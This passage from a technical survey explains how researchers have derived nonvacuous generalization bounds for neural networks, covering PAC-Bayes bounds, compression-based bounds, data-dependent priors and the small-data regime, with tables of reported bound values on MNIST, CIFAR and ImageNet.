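so the bound is 16.1%. The square-root formula would have given $0.028 + \sqrt{0.094/2}$, or 24.5%.

The difference arises because rare errors vary less from sample to sample than errors that occur half the time, but the square-root formula allows the same margin for both. If the training error were zero, the exact bound would be $1 - e^{-c}$, which is close to $c$ when $c$ is small. Making the penalty ten times smaller would then require a description only about ten times shorter, while the square-root formula would require one a hundred times shorter.

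The table gives results for four of the networks trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. The errors are those of the stochastic networks.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
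| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The larger of the two networks with two hidden layers has more than seven times as many weights as the smaller, but its divergence is less than 50% higher. In the first network, the divergence averages about a sixtieth of a bit per weight, although each weight is stored in 32 bits.

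The random-label network has almost the same architecture and the same images, but its divergence is 39 times larger. Its square-root term alone is 1.35, or 135 percentage points. The bound therefore differs sharply between true and random labels, as it must to explain Zhang and colleagues' results. For random labels, a posterior equal to the prior would have given a better bound than the one the search found. Its divergence would have been zero and its error about 50%, for a bound just above 50%. The search instead found a posterior that kept most of the memorized labels, which made the divergence large.

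Random guessing is wrong half the time on this task, so bounds of 16% to 22% are nonvacuous even by the stricter baseline, but they are five to six times the measured error. Dziugaite and Roy say they can demonstrate nontrivial generalization but can't entirely explain how well the networks generalize. Testing on held-out images gave bounds of around 3% with much less work. The PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to the stochastic network, so a guarantee for the original network, which has fixed weights, requires a further argument.

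### Why flat regions help

A region of weight space is flat if the weights can change considerably without raising the training loss, and sharp if a small change raises it a lot. Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) argued that weights in a flat region can be written with fewer digits and therefore have a shorter description. Hinton and van Camp also trained small networks to minimize their error plus a KL divergence, but they didn't compute a generalization bound.

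The formula for Gaussians makes their argument quantitative. If a weight tolerates noise with twice the standard deviation, its description becomes about one bit shorter, as long as the noise is still much narrower than the prior. But a very flat region can still give a poor bound if it is far from the starting weights, because the description also gets longer with distance from the prior's center.

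Dziugaite and Roy worked from the hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good ones surrounds them. Their bounds show that such a volume existed around each of their networks trained on true labels. They left open whether gradient descent reliably finds such solutions and, if so, why.

### Training on the bound from the start

Dziugaite and Roy trained a network first and then searched for a posterior distribution around its weights. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, used the bound as the training objective from the start. The posterior begins equal to the prior, so their divergence is zero, and it moves away only where the better fit lowers the bound by more than the added divergence raises it. A single run then produces both a network and a bound on its error, without setting any data aside.

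They also replaced the square-root formula, which is loose when errors are rare. It comes from the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$. For $q < p$ there is another inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge (p-q)^2/(2p)$, which is tighter whenever $p$ is below 1/4. Substituting it leaves the unknown risk on both sides, but the result is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{R(Q)}$, and solving it gives

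$$R(Q) \le \left(\sqrt{\hat R(Q) + \frac c2} + \sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2.$$

Here $c$ has $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(n/\delta)$, and $n$ in place of $n-1$. For the 600-unit network above, this formula would have lowered the bound only from 24.5% to 24.1%, because the bound is so close to 1/4. The advantage grows as the bound gets smaller. With a training error of 2% and $c = 0.01$, the square-root formula gives 9.1%, the quadratic one 5.2%, and exact inversion about 4.7%.

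Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, tested the approach on all ten MNIST classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. With a prior centered on random starting weights, their best bound was 21.7%. It came from a small convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters across the whole image, and the stochastic network's test error was 5.1%. A fully connected network reached a bound of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. (Priors learned from part of the data gave far lower bounds.)

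The new objective improved the networks more than it improved the bounds. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on the older square-root objective, the bound was 22.8%, only about a point higher than with the new objective, but the test error was 8.7%. Even the new objective produced a much less accurate network than ordinary training, which gave the same architecture a test error of 0.9% with no bound in the objective. The KL term dominates the objective and keeps the posterior near the prior. Weakening the KL penalty lowered the test error to about 3% but raised the bound to 28.2%.

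The earlier paper by Rivasplata and colleagues reported a much tighter bound, 2.3% on ten-class MNIST with a prior that did not depend on the data. That bound is hard to reconcile with the later paper's results. Two researchers co-wrote both papers, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. With 50,000 training images, a bound of 2.3% requires a divergence below 1,200 nats even if the training error is zero. The later networks trained on the quadratic objective had divergences of more than 6,000 nats, so the 21.7% figure is safer to rely on.

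Researchers are still refining the objective. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) derives an objective directly from the binary-KL inequality, but describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks as still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

### Removing differences that make no difference

The order of the hidden units is not the only symmetry that inflates the divergence. Most of these networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate the problem with a network that has a single hidden unit:

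$$f(x) = w_2\max(w_1x, 0).$$

If we multiply $w_1$ by any positive number $t$ and divide $w_2$ by $t$, the network computes the same function. But if we rescale a whole posterior this way, its divergence from a fixed Gaussian prior grows roughly as $t^2$. Two stochastic networks that behave identically can therefore have bounds that differ by any amount. Their flatness can differ too, because rescaling changes how much noise each weight tolerates.

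Ideally, we would compare the prior and posterior as distributions over functions instead of weights. The divergence between them is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, and it still gives a valid PAC-Bayes bound, but it is intractable to compute. An intermediate option is to describe the network by the signs of its weights and the products of its weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling leaves unchanged. But a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and paths that share a connection are not independent, so this divergence has no usable formula either.

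Rouchouse and colleagues therefore keep the weights and look for the best rescaling factor for each hidden unit. Rescaling changes neither the risk nor the empirical risk of the posterior, and the search needs no extra union bound because the theorem already covers every posterior, including the rescaled ones. For a Gaussian prior centered on zero, they prove that the best set of factors is unique. A simple procedure finds it by updating one unit at a time with an explicit formula.

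They tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 5.2 million weights. Rescaling typically removed about three quarters of the divergence, a portion that had reflected no difference in behavior. The bound typically fell by about half, which made some vacuous bounds nonvacuous.

Rescaling may tighten a bound less if researchers have already tuned it. Rouchouse and colleagues started from ordinary trained networks, with the same amount of noise in every weight and a prior centered on zero. Dziugaite and Roy optimized the weights and variances against the bound, so their search could already move toward a scaling that gave a tighter bound. They also centered their prior on the random starting weights, and the proof that there is a single best rescaling doesn't cover that case.

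## How did compression extend the bounds to larger image models?

Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds covered a two-class version of MNIST. By then, to run networks on phones, engineers had written programs that shrink a trained network's file many times over with little loss of accuracy. A description-length bound depends on the size of that file, so theorists could use these programs too.

### A file format is a prior

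A file format is a code for networks, so it serves as the prior in a description-length bound. Files are short on average only if likely networks get short codes. Designing a compressor therefore amounts to guessing which networks training will produce, as Zhou, Veitch and colleagues point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018).

The theorem covers every file in the format at once, so a compressor may change the network. The bound applies to the network decoded from the file rather than the original.

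The format also needs a rule for weighting files of different lengths. Zhou and colleagues assume that no file is longer than $2^{72}$ bits and give every length the same weight, which adds only 72 bits, or nine bytes.

### Deriving compressibility from noise stability

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) looked for a measurable property that would guarantee that a trained network has a short description. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise vector was a tenth as long as the input vector, and its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

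The reason lies in how a layer's weight matrix $A$ treats its inputs. Real inputs tend to line up with the directions that $A$ stretches most, while random noise spreads over all directions, so the signal grows more than the noise does. Arora and colleagues measure this with the layer cushion, the largest $\mu$ for which

$$\|Ax\| \ge \mu\,\|A\|_F\,\|x\|$$

for every input $x$ that reaches the layer from a training example. Here $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A layer's sensitivity to Gaussian noise is exactly $1/\mu^2$.

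If later layers damp noise, we can store a layer imprecisely, as long as the errors behave like random noise. To make the errors behave this way, Arora and colleagues fix random matrices $M_1, \dots, M_k$ with entries of $\pm1$ before seeing the data. For each $M_j$, they multiply its entries by the matching entries of the layer's weight matrix $A$ and store the sum, $\langle A, M_j\rangle$. They then replace $A$ with the average of the matrices $\langle A, M_j\rangle M_j$. The random matrices don't add to the length of the description because they don't depend on the data. The description therefore needs only the $k$ stored sums, and larger cushions allow a smaller $k$.

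The method worked well on some layers and badly on others. It described the twelfth layer's 2.4 million weights with about 23,000 numbers, but needed 3.5 million numbers for the sixth layer's 590,000 weights. The sixth layer alone makes the bound vacuous for 50,000 training images, even before including constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The bound was still much smaller than norm-based bounds, the best of which was about $10^{15}$ on the same scale.

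### Prune, quantize, encode and subtract

Zhou and colleagues ran an existing kind of compressor and measured the file. Their first test was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 weights, on all ten MNIST classes. Stored at 32 bits per weight, it takes up about 1,700 KiB. They compressed it in three steps:

- Pruning set all but 1.5% of the weights to zero, with further training to repair the damage. About 6,500 weights remained.
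- Quantization rounded each remaining weight to one of the values in a 16-entry codebook for its layer, so that a weight takes 4 bits.
- Encoding recorded where the remaining weights are, using arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on more common symbols.

The resulting file was 8.1 KiB. The 4-bit values take up about 3.2 KiB, so more than half the file records positions.

The rounded weights are still more precise than they need to be. Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every remaining weight, with a standard deviation of 5% of the range of weights in its filter, and accuracy hardly fell. They took advantage of this by using a prior that centers a Gaussian on the weights in every possible file. If the Gaussians around two codebook values overlap almost completely, the bit that distinguishes those values no longer adds to the effective size. If all 16 values overlapped this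 much, none of the four bits per weight would count. For LeNet-5, this method saved 1.88 KiB, or about 2.4 bits per remaining weight, which left an effective size of 6.23 KiB.

That is about 35,400 nats, or 0.59 nats for each of the 60,000 images. With no training errors, the exact bound would be $1 - e^{-0.59}$, or 45%. Zhou and colleagues report a bound of 46% with 95% confidence.

The ImageNet experiment used a 5.93 MiB version of MobileNet, a network designed to be small. Pruning removed two thirds of the weights, and quantization reduced most of the others to 5 or 6 bits each. The compressed file was 452 KiB, and accounting for noise tolerance reduced its effective size by 102 KiB, to 350 KiB. The noisy network classified 65% of the training images correctly. Its top-1 error, the share of images on which its best guess is wrong, was provably below 96.5%. Its top-5 error, the share on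 which all of its best five guesses are wrong, was provably below 89%.

A network with 96.5% error is still right 35 times as often as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The square-root formula would have given a bound of about $0.35 + 0.88$, or 123%, so Zhou and colleagues needed a sharper inequality. They used a bound due to Olivier Catoni that, like the binary-KL inequality, stays informative when the description is long compared with the number of examples.

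They also applied the plain description-length bound, without noise, to SqueezeNet, which other researchers had already compressed to 0.47 MiB, and got a bound of 98.6%. There was still no nonvacuous bound for larger networks such as AlexNet, which has 61 million weights.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that a sharp ImageNet bound would require a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, compressed to an effective 30 KiB. The binary-KL inequality supports this estimate, giving such a network an error bound of about 32%, two points above its 30% test error.

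### Training in a random subspace

Pruned networks need long files because they must record which weights remain. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this in their 2022 paper by restricting training from the start. They write the network's $D$ weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix, and $w$ is a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Training adjusts only $w$. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file only has to contain $w$. Chunyuan Li and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how hard a task is, by finding the smallest $d$ that still lets the network fit the data.

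A dense matrix $P$ has $D \times d$ entries, which makes training slow. Lotfi and colleagues built $P$ from two much smaller random matrices, which worked about as well as a dense matrix. This reduced the computation for each multiplication from the order of $Dd$ to the order of $\sqrt{Dd}$.

Lotfi and colleagues next rounded each entry of $w$ to one of a few levels, and trained the levels along with $w$. Rounding interferes with gradient descent because a tiny change in an entry usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. They therefore computed the gradient for $w$ as if there had been no rounding, and updated each level using the combined gradients of the entries rounded to it.

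Arithmetic coding then shortens the file. If a share $p_k$ of the numbers falls on level $k$, the numbers take about $-d\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$ bits. Storing each level takes another 16 bits, and storing its frequency takes about $\log_2 d$ bits. The MNIST network had $d = 1{,}000$ and seven levels, so its numbers take at most 2,810 bits, the levels 112 and the frequencies 70, for a total of less than 400 bytes.

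Lotfi and colleagues also tried different values of $d$, numbers of levels, learning rates and ways of initializing the levels, and kept the combination with the best bound. Choosing among $H$ combinations listed in advance adds $\log_2 H$ bits to the description. Their full grid has 720 combinations, so the search added less than 10 bits.

The table compares bounds on the error rate, in percent, computed with priors that used none of the data. The last column gives the size of the compressed description used for the 2022 bounds.

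| Dataset | Random guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Size (KiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94.6 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | – | 93.5 | 46.3 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR figures in the fourth column by running Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method themselves. For ImageNet, Lotfi and colleagues give 93.5% in their tables but 94.1% in their text.

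Most of the improvement came from the subspace. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the other steps, the MNIST description grew from 0.4 to 6.5 KiB and the bound rose to 47.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply once pruning had removed about half the weights. The description was still 57.8 KiB, and the bound was 100%.

Using weights already trained on ImageNet as $\theta_0$ lowered the bound further, to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.3% on CIFAR-100. The prior is still valid because the ImageNet weights don't depend on the CIFAR images used to compute the bound, but the bound covers only what the network learned from CIFAR.

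### What makes a network compressible

These bounds vary with the structure of the data, as any explanation of generalization must. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network had a shorter description at the same accuracy, and a better bound. They then rearranged the pixels of every image, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters detect. The convolutional network lost its advantage, while the fully connected one was unaffected because it does not use the arrangement of pixels. With shuffled labels, the error bound was 100% for both networks at every value of $d$.

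A network that reproduces random labels needs a description about as long as the labels, because few strings of labels can be compressed much. There are fewer than $2^{m-c+1}$ files of at most $m-c$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{1-c}$ of all $m$-bit strings of labels can be shortened by $c$ bits or more. The same limit applies to a network stored with a list of corrections for its mistakes, since together they encode the labels. CIFAR-10's true labels take 20.3 KiB in raw form, but the best network and its corrections needed only 8.6 KiB.

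Zhou and colleagues prove a more general result: a training procedure that overfits must produce networks with long descriptions. Imagine $n$ pairs of examples, with a coin flip deciding which member of each pair goes into the training set. If the network makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new ones, its errors give away something about the coin flips. The network must therefore contain that information. With an average training error of $\hat r$ and an average risk of $r$, their formula is equivalent to an average description length of at least

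$$n\left[h\!\left(\frac{r+\hat r}{2}\right) - \frac{h(r)+h(\hat r)}{2}\right] \text{ bits},$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

For a network that fits 50,000 random labels perfectly and has 90% error on new images, this comes to about 38,000 bits. For one with no training errors and 14% test error, like the network Zhang and colleagues trained on true CIFAR-10 labels, it is about 3,700 bits. No compressor can average fewer bits than this unless the networks overfit less.

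However, moderate compressibility is weak evidence of generalization. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels and then pruned it. Even when all the labels were random, they could remove half the weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. The networks differed only under heavier pruning, when accuracy fell faster for those trained with a larger share of random labels.

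### What compression costs

The compressed networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, sometimes much less. Applying the binary-KL inequality to Lotfi and colleagues' bounds and file sizes gives training error estimates of roughly 4% on MNIST, a third on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet network had a training error of 35%. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 network thus makes about twice as many errors on the training images, but its bound is three points lower because its shorter description reduces the bound by more than the extra errors raise it.

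In *Position*, a critique of generalization measures, Zhang and Louis (2025) object that such a bound mostly reflects the quality of the compression scheme. When they tested the 2022 method, the compressed network's training error was large and rose toward its test error as the training set grew. The KL divergence stayed almost flat as the number of examples increased, and they conclude that it doesn't reflect how hard the learning problem is. This second point is weaker than the first, because the description can hardly change in length if $d$ and the number of levels stay the same, so some of the flatness comes from holding them fixed. When Lotfi and colleagues chose $d$ separately for each dataset, it rose from 1,000 for MNIST to 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

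Compression also gives tighter bounds for small networks. In Lotfi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images. Larger networks usually generalize better, but their compressed descriptions were longer, even though they shrank by a greater factor. The paper's experiments took about 8,000 GPU hours.

The guarantee covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended Arora and colleagues' theorem to the original network, but the extended theorem doesn't give a useful numerical bound for a large image model.

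### Image-model bounds since 2022

Researchers have since published much lower bounds, mainly by evaluating networks on data not used to train them. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, trained an 18-layer network on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then used Lotfi and colleagues' tools to compress a small add-on trained on the other half. The combined network had an error bound of 20.15% and a test error of 14.95%. But the add-on compressed to only about 30 bytes and improved the network marginally, if at all. Nearly all the learning happened in the first stage, and the bound includes only the bits from the second. Lotfi and colleagues themselves object to learned priors for this reason.

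Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, do not use compression. They split the training data into five parts, train a network on four of them and test it on the fifth. They also measure how often this network disagrees with one trained on all the data. For unmodified 50-layer networks, this gave upper bounds on test error of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the measured test errors were 4.3% and 19.4%. On ImageNet they reached a bound of 23.1%, but for a different kind of classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar reference images. Similarity is measured with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels.

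*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) also aimed to cover ordinary trained networks. Bazinet and colleagues computed a version of this bound and got upper bounds on error of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error of random guessing on both.

None of these results gives a shorter description of everything a network has learned. Göring and colleagues compared their bounds with earlier ones in October 2026, and the compression bounds they listed for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were still the 58.2% and 94.6% from 2022.

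## Do data-dependent priors prove more than a held-out test?

A prior centered on random weights contains no information about the task, so the KL divergence reflects everything the network learned. Researchers can make the divergence much smaller by training the prior on part of the data. This lowered the best bound on CIFAR-10 error from 58.2% to 16.6%, but a held-out test on the same images might have given an equally tight bound.

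### Why the prior must predict the posterior

If a share $p$ of the networks drawn from the prior make few training errors, a posterior that contains only such networks has a divergence from the prior of at least $\ln(1/p)$. A divergence of 100 nats therefore requires a prior that produces a good network with probability at least $e^{-100}$, which is tiny but far higher than random weights usually achieve. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) makes the related argument that, for a wide range of PAC-Bayes bounds, the guarantee depends only on how empirical risk is distributed under the prior.

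The prior must be independent of the sample used to evaluate the bound, but it may depend on the distribution the sample came from. Langford and Blum asked in 2003 which prior would be best for someone who knew that distribution. Let $Q(S)$ be the posterior that training produces from a sample $S$. The average divergence from any prior $P$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P) = \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q(S)\|P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*\|P), \qquad P^* = \mathbb{E}_S[Q(S)].$$

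Only the second part depends on $P$, and it is zero when $P = P^*$. The best prior is therefore $P^*$, the expected posterior, which is the mixture of all the posteriors that training would produce on different samples. The first part measures how much information the trained weights contain about the particular sample. Computing $P^*$ requires the true distribution, which nobody knows, so researchers call it the oracle prior and try to approximate it.

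### Splitting the data

The simplest approximation uses some of the $n$ examples to train the prior and evaluates the bound on the other $m$. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, write the resulting bound as

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_m(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{n-m}) + \ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}.$$

Here $P_{n-m}$ is the learned prior and $\hat R_m$ is the empirical risk on the remaining $m$ examples. The posterior $Q$ may depend on all $n$ examples.

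Using some of the data to train the prior leaves fewer examples in the denominator of the bound's penalty. If half the data go into the prior, the divergence has to fall by more than half before the penalty shrinks, and it usually falls by much more. With 30,000 MNIST images left for evaluation, a bound of 1.5% requires a divergence below about 450 nats, even if the network makes no errors on those images. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' networks with random priors had divergences above 6,000 nats.

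### Using all the data twice

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, found a way to avoid the split. If a prior hardly changes when someone replaces any single example, it should reflect the distribution rather than the particular sample. Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomized procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. For a prior $P(S)$ chosen in this way, all $n$ examples can shape the prior and evaluate the bound:

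$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P(S)) + \ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The privacy penalty doesn't vanish as the sample grows, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds about 0.006 to the right-hand side. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the penalty is 0.51, and the error bound can't be lower than about 40% even if everything else is zero.

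A small $\varepsilon$ severely limits what the prior can learn. One private procedure draws the prior's center at random, with density proportional to $e^{-\tau \hat L(w)}$, where $\hat L(w)$ is the training loss of the weights $w$. A larger $\tau$ makes well-fitting weights more likely. If the loss has a range of 1, a single draw is $2\tau/n$-differentially private, so with $n = 60{,}000$ training examples, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a $\tau$ of at most 3,000.

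On MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy used $\tau = 1{,}000$ for the prior. As they raised the posterior's $\tau$ from 3,000 to 30,000 and then 100,000, test error fell from 12% to 7% and then 6%, but the bound rose from 21% to 35% and then 65%. Part of the increase came from their estimate of the divergence, which becomes very loose at high $\tau$. An older bound that depends on $\tau$ but not on the labels was already vacuous at 30,000, because it also had to hold for random labels, which a network can memorize at such values.

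These figures also assume that the prior's center is close enough to a differentially private one. Drawing the center exactly from the required distribution is intractable, so Dziugaite and Roy used a noisy form of gradient descent that approaches that distribution over time. They proved that a close approximation is good enough, but they couldn't measure how close theirs was. They never saw a test error above its bound, though they acknowledge that a failure of this assumption could go unnoticed if the bounds are loose.

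### When knowing the distribution is not enough

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* that a learned prior can be better than the oracle prior. They adapted Nagarajan and Kolter's example of a linear classifier whose weights accumulate the noise in its training inputs. Their version has 100 examples and uses a step size of $1/t$ at training step $t$.

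The noise in the $t$-th example therefore contributes to the variance of the weights in proportion to $1/t^2$. The first example accounts for 61% of that variance, and the first 24 for 98%. Even someone who knew the distribution couldn't predict this noise, because it is specific to the sample. With the oracle prior, the expected bound is at least 1.1. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, most of the noise becomes predictable, and 76 examples are left for evaluation. The expected bound is then at most about 0.15.

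The result applies to "linear" PAC-Bayes bounds, in which the divergence appears outside any square root or logarithm. There, a learned prior gives a tighter bound than the oracle prior when it reduces the expected divergence *per evaluation example* by enough to offset a small increase in the confidence term and any bias from leaving out the examples used to learn the prior. Learning the prior from the examples that most influence the final weights helps.

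In real networks, too, early training determined much of the outcome. Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on only the first part, with the same starting weights and the same early examples in the same order. The second network's weights predicted the first's fairly well. Once the first part contained 40% of the data, adding fresh examples from the same source no longer improved the prediction.

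The prior was centered on these predicted weights. When the posterior was centered on weights from ordinary training on MNIST, the error bound was 11%. Training to a lower error made the bound looser, which suggests that the extra training moved the weights in ways that were hard to predict.

Dziugaite and colleagues got tighter bounds by training the posterior to minimize the bound. For a fully connected MNIST network with a random prior, the average bound was 30.3% and the test error was 11.6%. Using 70% of the data to learn the prior reduced the bound to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. They also used the random-prior run to try to reproduce Rivasplata and colleagues' 2.3% bound, but couldn't, even after corresponding with that group.

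The table compares error-rate bounds (in percent) from learned priors with the best bounds that used no data in the prior, taken from Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 paper.

| Dataset | No data in prior | Dziugaite and colleagues | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8 | 38 | – | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 23 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
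| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | – | – | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | – | 40.9 |

The networks behind these bounds are also more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average error of about 20%, higher than the 16% from ordinary training of the same architecture. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight bounds from learned priors on six datasets and finds that regularizing the prior during its training matters. Clerico and colleagues improved on Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' training methods by estimating the error rate directly instead of optimizing a smooth stand-in for it.

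### A validation score in disguise?

Lotfi and colleagues object to learned priors, including their own. Their method trains an ordinary network on the first part of the data, then adjusts it within a random subspace using the second part. The best bounds came from very small subspaces, even for hard datasets, and the divergence fell nearly to zero. The network had learned almost everything before the part of training that the bound covers.

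If the second stage changes nothing, the only remaining charge is for choosing the size of the subspace, which is at most $\ln D$ for a network with $D$ weights. The PAC-Bayes bound then becomes

$$R(h) \le \hat R_m(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(Dm/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}.$$

The bound with a data-dependent prior is Hoeffding's held-out bound with a larger margin. For a network with ten million weights and 25,000 images not used to choose the prior, the margin is 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 0.8 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

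Lotfi and colleagues tested the objection on CIFAR-10 by training a network on a small fraction of the data and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the rest. The resulting bound matched or beat earlier bounds that used learned priors. They conclude that those earlier bounds were low because the priors already had low validation error, which does not help explain why the networks generalize.

In coding terms, a compressed network and a list of corrections encode the training labels only if the prior was fixed in advance. If the prior was learned, decoding them requires a network already trained on some of those labels.

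### What the remaining data can still teach

Dziugaite and colleagues see a critical difference between the two kinds of bound. Their posterior depends on the entire sample, so a PAC-Bayes bound covers a network that has learned from all the data. A network with a held-out bound can't learn from the held-out examples, and if a team retrains it on everything after the test, the test result doesn't cover the retrained network.

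But the formula limits this advantage, because each nat by which the remaining examples move the posterior away from the prior adds $1/m$ to the penalty. When the divergence is close to zero, as in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments, those examples have hardly trained the network. The advantage is real only if a small movement makes the network noticeably more accurate.

A learned prior also lets the evaluation examples contribute to training, so no data has to be set aside only for testing. But those examples must not influence the prior, and trying several ways of splitting the data requires a union bound.

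When data is plentiful, setting aside some examples for a test does little harm to training. If a network makes 1% errors on 10,000 held-out images, the binary-KL inequality limits its risk to about 1.3%. Dziugaite and colleagues say that anyone who just wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small fraction.

### Thirty examples

The case for PAC-Bayes should be strongest when data are scarce, because holding out examples for a test then hurts training most. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) tested this on artificial tasks with 30 examples each. The learner had to predict one of two labels from a single number.

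To give both methods a good chance, they used 80,000 practice tasks to train neural networks that turn a small dataset into a classifier, with a separate network for each type of bound. For PAC-Bayes, the network also produced a prior from part of the dataset. They then computed the bounds at 90% confidence on 1,024 new tasks.

The best PAC-Bayes bounds used 12 examples for the prior and 18 for evaluation. They were slightly tighter than any held-out bound based on the Chernoff (binary-KL) inequality. But the tightest bounds came from the exact binomial tail bound on held-out data, with 12 examples for training and 18 for testing. This bound is the highest error rate at which the observed number of mistakes, or fewer, would occur with probability $\delta$. For one mistake in 18 at 90% confidence ($\delta = 0.1$), the binomial tail bound is 20% and the Chernoff bound is 24%.

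Foong and colleagues proved that part of this gap is unavoidable with the usual PAC-Bayes proof. When the posterior equals the prior, the best bound such a proof can give is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound. The standard binary-KL version is looser still because it includes a $\ln(2\sqrt{m})$ term, where $m$ is the number of examples. This term hardly matters for 50,000 images, but with 18 examples it adds 2.1 nats, almost as much as the 2.3 nats added by requiring 90% confidence.

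The classifiers trained for the PAC-Bayes bound were more accurate, even though their guarantee was weaker. At the same 12–18 split, those trained for the held-out bound had roughly twice the true error, so learning from all 30 examples did help. The experiment covers only one-dimensional problems, and in practice nobody has thousands of similar tasks for tuning the prior.

### Priors for prompts

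A good prior can also come from general knowledge of the task. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) computes bounds for prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. The model stays fixed and the learner chooses only the prompt, so the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior assigns to that prompt. These probabilities also come from a language model.

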